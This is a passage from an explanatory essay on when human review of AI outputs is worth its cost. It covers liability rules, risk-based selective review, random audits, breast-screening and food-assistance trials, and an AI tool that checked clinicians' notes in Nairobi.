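In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that such fears are exaggerated. They point out that if all employers use one hiring algorithm and the number of jobs is fixed, as many candidates will go without work as if each employer used a different one. They add that a single algorithm's faults may be easier to detect and remove. The argument about jobs doesn't apply to legal deadlines, because one client's missed deadline doesn't help another client meet theirs. The point about detection does apply, but only if someone looks for a pattern in the errors.

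Reviewers who work on one case at a time may correct an error without realising that it is part of a pattern. Fox and colleagues tested three scribes, and one repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. This omission accounted for 53 findings over 22 consultations for that scribe and none for the other two. A doctor who saw one of these notes might just add the diagnosis, leaving the next doctor to find the same fault.

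Reporting a recurring error can prevent far more harm than correcting a single instance of it. Suppose a flaw will affect 100 memos, each reviewed by a different lawyer with an independent 50% chance of noticing it. If the lawyers only correct their own memos, about 50 errors will escape. If the first lawyer to notice the flaw reports it and the firm fixes it immediately, only about one error will escape on average. If each lawyer's chance of noticing is 20%, reporting reduces the number of escaped errors from about 80 to about four.

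These figures depend on reviewers not all missing the same errors. If the flaw is a plausible misreading of a new statute, every lawyer may miss it for the same reason, and a thousand reviews may provide little more protection than one. Review by a different AI might help. Wu and colleagues found that a model improved medical advice by 2.6 percentage points more on their combined score when it reviewed another model's work instead of its own.

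### Whose losses count

The client, the law firm and the public may each lose a different amount from the same error. In the earlier example of the faulty machine, if the buyer has a $2 million claim against the supplier and its lawyer misses the deadline, the buyer, who is the client, loses the whole claim. The firm might lose $100,000 in uninsured costs and business, while its insurer compensates the client. The public's loss is harder to define. The supplier keeps the $2 million, so much of the client's loss is a transfer, but suppliers may take less care if they can escape such claims. The table uses an illustrative public loss of $400,000. It assumes that severe errors occur in 0.05% of memos, that lawyers catch half of them, and that a review costs $170, including the cost of false overrides.

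| Whose loss counts | Loss per severe error | Loss prevented per review | Net value per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | $100,000 | $25 | −$145 |
| The client's, before any compensation | $2,000,000 | $500 | $330 |
| The public's | $400,000 | $100 | −$70 |

In medicine the public's loss is usually closer to the individual's, because nobody gains when a doctor misses a tumour.

The net value of review also depends on who pays for it. In the table, each party pays the full $170, but a firm that bills the client for the half hour at a profit gains from the review even when it prevents nothing.

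Changes in insurance can bring the firm's loss closer to the client's. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders haven't checked their cover. If an exclusion left the firm to pay the full $2 million itself, review would become worthwhile for the firm too. Even then, a firm can't pay more than it owns, so it may neglect risks of losses several times its assets. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

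### Sharing liability between the AI's maker and its user

The law can change these private losses by deciding who pays for an error. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model a company that chooses how accurate to make an AI and what to charge for it. A user, such as a doctor, decides whether to buy the AI and how much effort to put into judging a treatment. The AI predicts whether the patient has a disease, and the doctor's effort may reveal that treatment wouldn't help anyway. A wrong decision harms someone else, and the law divides liability for that harm between the company and the doctor.

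If the doctor knows how accurate the AI is, the best rule is to hold the doctor fully liable. The doctor then puts in the right amount of effort, and the company has a reason to make the AI accurate because doctors will pay more for an AI that reduces their expected liability.

If the doctor overrates the AI, this no longer works. The apparent benefit of a little more effort is proportional to

(doctor's share of the bill) × (chance the doctor thinks the AI is wrong) × (harm)

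A doctor who thinks the AI errs 1% of the time, when the true rate is 5%, sees only a fifth of the benefit of reviewing its output and puts too little effort into it. Shifting half of the liability to the company would reduce the benefit the doctor sees to a tenth of the true value. In this model, shared liability can therefore help only by making the AI more accurate.

That effect can be useful when doctors' trust rises faster than accuracy. The company then spends too much on accuracy, because doctors overpay for each improvement. If it has to pay part of the bill, it will choose a less accurate AI, and doctors may work harder in response. When trust rises more slowly than accuracy, the company spends too little, and sharing the bill could make the AI either more or less accurate.

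Overestimating an AI's accuracy can also matter more as the AI improves. A doctor who overestimates it by half a percentage point underestimates the number of errors by 5% when the error rate is 10%, but by 50% when the error rate is 1%.

The model describes review only loosely, since the doctor never checks the AI's prediction itself. It also assumes that the doctor can pay the damages. Obidzinski and Oytana cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that manufacturers should sometimes pay part of the damages when users can't pay them in full. A lawmaker choosing the best split of liability would need to know how users' trust responds to accuracy, which probably varies between AIs.

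Making the user pay also works poorly if prices don't reflect a designer's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce harm most cheaply. It notes that a supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or search component that caused the error is not. European law is shifting some of the burden to makers. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt product liability rules that let courts presume a product was defective when its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, unless the maker shows otherwise.

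### Risk aversion and other uses of the money

Even if everyone agreed on L, some firms might reasonably pay for reviews that cost more than the expected loss they prevent. Suppose one memo in 10,000 contains a $2 million error, and lawyers catch half of these errors. Each review prevents $100 in expected losses and costs $170. A firm worth $2.5 million might still pay for it, because a single uncaught error would cost it most of its value.

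Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the small firm should be willing to pay about $200 for each review, so the review is worthwhile. A firm worth $200 million should be willing to pay only about $100.50, because it can absorb the loss. Risk aversion is therefore a good reason for some firms to review beyond the break-even rate, but a weak one for a large hospital group or a government. Insurance may protect the small firm more cheaply than review. Insurers are less likely to cover the repeated errors they fear, although separate reviews may not catch those either.

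The money spent on review might prevent more harm elsewhere. Reviewing 10,000 of these memos would cost $1.7 million, including the cost of false overrides, and prevent $1 million in expected losses. If better citation software or more time on difficult cases would prevent $2 million in losses for the same money, spending it on review instead leaves clients worse off on average.

The reply is strongest when review limits how many people get help. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than any AI they tested. If a clinic used the safest system and its doctors caught half of the severe errors, reviewing the advice for 100 patients would remove the risk of severe harm for about 1.5 of them. Dropping review would prevent slightly more harm than keeping it if the clinic could then advise five more patients who would otherwise get no help.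 With the least safe system, the clinic would have to advise about 100 more patients to make up for dropping review.

These are benchmark scores, and almost all real patients would get some care without the AI. The clinic would also have to use the doctors' time to reach those who wouldn't. If it kept the savings instead, its patients would face more risk and no other patients would benefit.

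## Reviewing some outputs instead of all of them

Deming's rule, to test everything or nothing, assumes that every part has the same chance of being defective. AI errors are rarely spread so evenly. An AI might get routine deadlines right nearly every time but often fail when a claim involves foreign law. If a firm can tell in advance which memos are risky, it can review those and send the rest unread. Reviewing the risky memos may still be worthwhile when the average error rate is too low to justify checking them all.

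### What a risk score is worth

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 memos and gets 30 wrong. A risk score flags 100 memos, which contain 20 of the 30 errors. As in the memo example, lawyers catch 70% of the errors in the memos they review and spoil 2% of the correct ones. Each review costs $150, each escaped error costs $20,000, and each spoiled memo costs $1,000.

| | All 1,000 memos | The flagged 100 | The other 900 |
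|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Losses that review prevents | $420,000 | $280,000 | $140,000 |
| Harm from false overrides | $19,400 | $1,600 | $17,800 |
| Cost of reviewing | $150,000 | $15,000 | $135,000 |
| Net value of review | $250,600 | $263,400 | −$12,800 |

Reviewing only the flagged tenth is worth $12,800 more than reviewing everything, because the other 900 memos have an error rate of 1.1%, just below the break-even rate of 1.2%. It also frees 450 hours of the lawyers' time, but 16 AI errors escape instead of 9. The table already includes the cost of those seven extra errors, at $20,000 each. If an escaped error cost more than about $21,800, reviewing everything would be worth more.

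Selective review has a bigger advantage over full review when the AI makes fewer errors. If the AI made only 9 errors and 6 were among the flagged memos, reviewing everything would lose about $43,800, while reviewing the flagged tenth would gain about $67,100. As long as the flagged tenth contains two thirds of the errors, reviewing it is worthwhile until the average error rate falls to about 0.18%.

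The score has to leave few errors among the memos it doesn't flag, but most of the memos it flags can be correct, as 80 of the 100 are in the example. If more than 10 of the 30 errors are among the unflagged 900, those memos are worth reviewing too. A score that put 15 of the errors in the flagged tenth would be far better than chance, which would put 3 there, but a firm that relied on it would be about $57,300 worse off than if it reviewed everything.

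Ideally, a firm would review every memo whose own chance of being wrong is above 1.2%, rather than exactly a tenth of them. To do that, the score must distinguish a memo with a 0.5% chance of error from one with a 3% chance, which takes far more data than distinguishing 5% from 50%. Where potential losses differ, the firm should rank memos by the chance of an error multiplied by its cost, since a few severe errors can account for most of the loss. The score also costs money, and in the example the firm could pay up to $12.80 per memo for it before reviewing everything became the better choice.

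### When the AI is confident and wrong

The cheapest risk score is the AI's own confidence, but using it to choose which memos to review means that nobody checks those in which the AI is confident but wrong. Suppose parliament shortens a time limit, the AI's information is out of date, and it confidently gives the old deadline in 20 more memos. The 900 unflagged memos would then contain 30 errors, and reviewing them would be worth about $267,600. The lawyers wouldn't notice, because they would still be correcting 14 errors in the 100 flagged memos.

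A firm can partly correct for overconfidence by comparing the AI's stated confidence with its record. If 4% of the memos with a stated confidence of 99% are wrong, the firm can treat such memos as having a 4% error rate, which is high enough to justify reviewing them all. But this correction doesn't show which memos are wrong, and it relies on a record from before the law changed. Signals from outside the model, such as a recent amendment to the statute or a different date from another model, may help more. The firm also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged memos.

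### Choosing which cases to give to people

Agarwal and colleagues presented a general method for setting the cut-offs alongside their fact-checking experiment. To make the AI's probabilities match its record, they first sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. If the adjusted probability that a statement is true is x, the AI's verdict is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

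The method then measures V(x), how often people are right when told that the AI's probability is x. A case should go to a person only if V(x) is higher than the AI's chance of being right. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than the AI. They did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

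The shape of V(x) also determines how much to tell people. If the curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards like a U, people do best when they see the AI's exact probability. If it isn't, they may do better with a vaguer signal, for example because a precise prediction makes them stop looking for evidence. Here the curve was roughly convex. Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict how five policies would perform, then tested the policies on new participants.

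| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept confident AI answers, and let people judge the rest with the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Accept confident AI answers, and let people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything with the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything with one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
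| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. The best policy took people about 20 seconds per statement on average, compared with 45 seconds when they judged every statement and saw the AI's exact probability. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system chose the cases. That was nearly true here. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted.

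GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86.4% of the time with web search. The method predicts that people who judged every statement with Sol's help would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would improve on the AI alone by about 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. The 0.4-point estimate may be too high if the statements that are hard for Sol are also harder for people than the ones that were hard for GPT-4o.

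Selective review can also miss many errors. Sol is wrong on between 31% and 50% of the statements the policy sends to people, so those statements contain at most about half of its errors, and the policy accepts the rest unread. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so some of the missed errors aren't real. Accepting the unread answers is still the best policy with these reviewers, because they would introduce more errors than they corrected.

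Professional reviewers might need different cut-offs. The participants did badly on confident cases mostly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have added 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists, by contrast, judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight.

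A firm that pays its reviewers should also send them fewer cases than the cut-offs suggest. At a probability of 50%, a person adds 12 percentage points of accuracy, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than 12% of what a mistake costs. At 33% or 69%, a person adds nothing, so any money spent on review is wasted.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

The largest trial of selective review is MASAI, which tested AI in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. A single radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). About 90% of mammograms had a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*).

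*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared this with standard double reading among 105,915 women randomly assigned to one or the other.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

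With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without it, so radiologists found the extra cancers without recalling many more healthy women.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is how many appear between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, which was the trial's main question. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

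The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Seeing those marks and the risk scores probably helped them find most of the extra cancers, since removing second readings would not by itself find more. The trial shows that a hospital can combine AI support with far fewer second readings, but it doesn't show what effect the triage had on its own.

At least one radiologist also read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial provides little evidence about leaving low-risk images entirely to the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a more relevant trial, ScreenTrustCAD. The AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%, and one radiologist with the AI detected 104% as many. If those results hold elsewhere, a second radiologist adds little once the AI has read the image, and the AI may find about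 as many cancers without any radiologist. A hospital would still need to know how many healthy women the AI would recall by itself.

### Pointing reviewers to part of a case

A reviewer can also skip parts of a document. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates this for food assistance in the United States, where states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027 if their payment errors reach 6%. It compares three ways for experienced staff to check caseworkers' decisions before the money goes out:

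- A statistical risk score picks the cases most likely to contain an error, and staff search chosen parts of each one, such as income.
- An AI reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, and staff check only the flags.
- Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the riskiest cases that have no flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold, the risk score alone brought 25 below it, the AI flags alone brought 19, and using both brought 26. In the median jurisdiction, using the risk score alone cost about seven times as much as using both.

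That cost advantage depends heavily on assumptions. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, that 80% of flags are real errors, and that staff correct 80% of those. Staff would therefore correct about 7.7 errors in an hour of checking flags. The simulation also assumes that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour of searching would fix only three parts, even if every part contained an error. No state has yet shown that an AI can flag these errors this reliably.

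The case for combining the two methods is stronger. An AI that reads the file can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Massachusetts stayed above the threshold even though staff checked every flag, because too many of its errors didn't show in the documents. A risk score can identify households likely to have such errors, but a person must then find the errors. Similarly, a law firm that checks only the passages its software flags will miss most omissions.

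Directing reviewers' attention can also make them overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made, so that people did not have to read a long log of its actions. The twelve participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These findings are preliminary because the study was so small.

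### Random audits

A firm that stops reviewing low-risk memos also stops learning how often they are wrong. It can estimate the AI's error rate on those memos by checking a random sample. This differs from planting errors, which tests the reviewers.

The firm can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below e if the auditors check about 3/e randomly chosen memos and find no errors. At an error rate of e, the chance that n memos are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/e. Auditors who catch only a share c of errors need to check about 3/(c·e) memos.

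| Error rate to rule out | Sample if auditors catch every error | Sample if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 246 | About 350 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,300 |

These samples are large enough only if the auditors find no errors. If perfect auditors find one error, they need about 390 memos to rule out an error rate of 1.2%. An AI that gets 0.5% of memos wrong, well below break-even, has only a 29% chance of getting all 246 memos right, so it would usually fail the smaller test.

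The memos must also be independent of each other. The 140 error-free briefs in Lijo's experiment drew on only 20 sets of company filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 briefs on different companies would be. The sample should come from the kind of work the firm plans to stop reviewing, since accuracy on domestic deadlines is weak evidence of accuracy on foreign ones.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has a similar design, in which physicians check an initial batch of the AI's decisions. If a batch contained 250 renewals and careful physicians found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. That may be low enough for a harmless cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can be fatal in the wrong patient, so the batch for such a drug would have to be much larger. An initial batch also can't reveal errors that begin later, for example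 after an update to the model or a new warning about a drug.

Ongoing audits can detect large changes in the error rate with much smaller samples. Suppose lawyers audit 50 unflagged memos a month for $7,500 and catch 70% of the errors. If the error rate among those memos jumps to 10%, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one error in the first month. If it rises only to 3.3%, as it did when the time limit changed, the chance is 69%. But they also have a 32% chance of finding at least one error in a month when the rate is still 1.1%, so a single error is a reason to audit more memos rather than to bring back full review.

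Lawyers have long used this kind of sampling in document review, where each side in a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents from a large collection. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read those near the top. They then run an elusion test, reading a random sample of the rest to estimate how many relevant documents they missed.

Suppose lawyers have found 9,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. They sample 1,500 of the unread ones, and 15, or 1%, turn out to be relevant. This implies that they missed about 1,000 relevant documents and found about 90% of the total. Allowing for chance in the sampling, they found between 85% and 94%. If they had left a million documents unread, the same 1% would mean 10,000 missed documents, more than they had found. Similarly, the unflagged memos in the first example contain a third of all the errors, even though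 only 1.1% of them are wrong.

### A second AI as the reviewer

A firm could have another AI check the memos that lawyers no longer read. Suppose this checker costs $2 per memo, catches half of the errors, and, like the lawyers, spoils 2% of correct memos at a cost of $1,000 each. Its break-even error rate is about 0.2%, compared with 1.2% for the lawyers. On the 900 unflagged memos, which contain 10 errors in total, the checker would have a net value of about $80,400, whereas the lawyers' review would lose $12,800.

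The checker costs so little that it needs to catch only about 10% of the errors in those 900 memos to be worth using. But it might catch fewer than that if it is the same model that wrote the memos and assigns high confidence to the same wrong answers. Most of the remaining cost comes from spoiled memos, so the firm could do better by having the AI flag possible errors for a lawyer instead of changing the memo itself.

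A wrong instruction can also make such a checker miss errors. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none, when it was told that 3% of drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30%. Under the time values in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135. Adding a warning that the 3% was unverified lowered the share of briefs with a wrong figure only to 17.5%.

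Leaving out the error rate may be safer than adding a warning. In the comparison described earlier, the stronger model that checked every line of a cheaper model's briefs wasn't told how reliable the drafter was. Lijo also cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, but warning the reviewer about the information did not. A firm could also require a fixed set of lookups and check the log, rather than leaving the decision to the reviewer. Doing 20 lookups that are probably pointless would bother a lawyer but not an AI, although they still cost money.

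The time spent checking can outweigh the benefit. The stronger model's checks found nothing to correct, and the two models together took 3.2 times as long as the stronger one took to write the briefs by itself.

### An AI that checks the clinician

The roles can also be reversed, with the AI reviewing the professional's work. In a trial at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a doctor. Michigan Public (2026) describes one who says the tool helped her catch an infant's possible heart defect, and that she would otherwise have sent the child home.

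Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of clinicians were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. That estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish that patients did better.

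Independent experts preferred the notes written with the AI. The odds that a note recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI, and the odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no clear improvement in the decisions it tracked, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure, so the AI may have improved the notes more than the care patients received.

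In this arrangement, the catch rate is the share of clinicians' mistakes that the AI flags, multiplied by the share of those flags that the clinician acts on properly. The second share seems to have been lower. Experts examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 28% of cases.

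Better decisions might also make little difference to most patients in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions get better by themselves. In the formula, most of the mistakes the AI could catch therefore have a small L. The few serious ones, like a missed heart defect, are too rare for a trial with 196 treatment failures to measure well, and some would cause harm long after 14 days.

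The AI cost about four cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it, so it doesn't have to prevent much harm to be worth using. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which would put the cost of the AI at about $8 per failure prevented. The true effect could range from 13 fewer failures to one more, and the $8 excludes the cost of building the tool and training staff. But at that price, a clinic has little reason to check only some of its patients' notes, and would gain more by finding out why clinicians disregard so many sound alerts.
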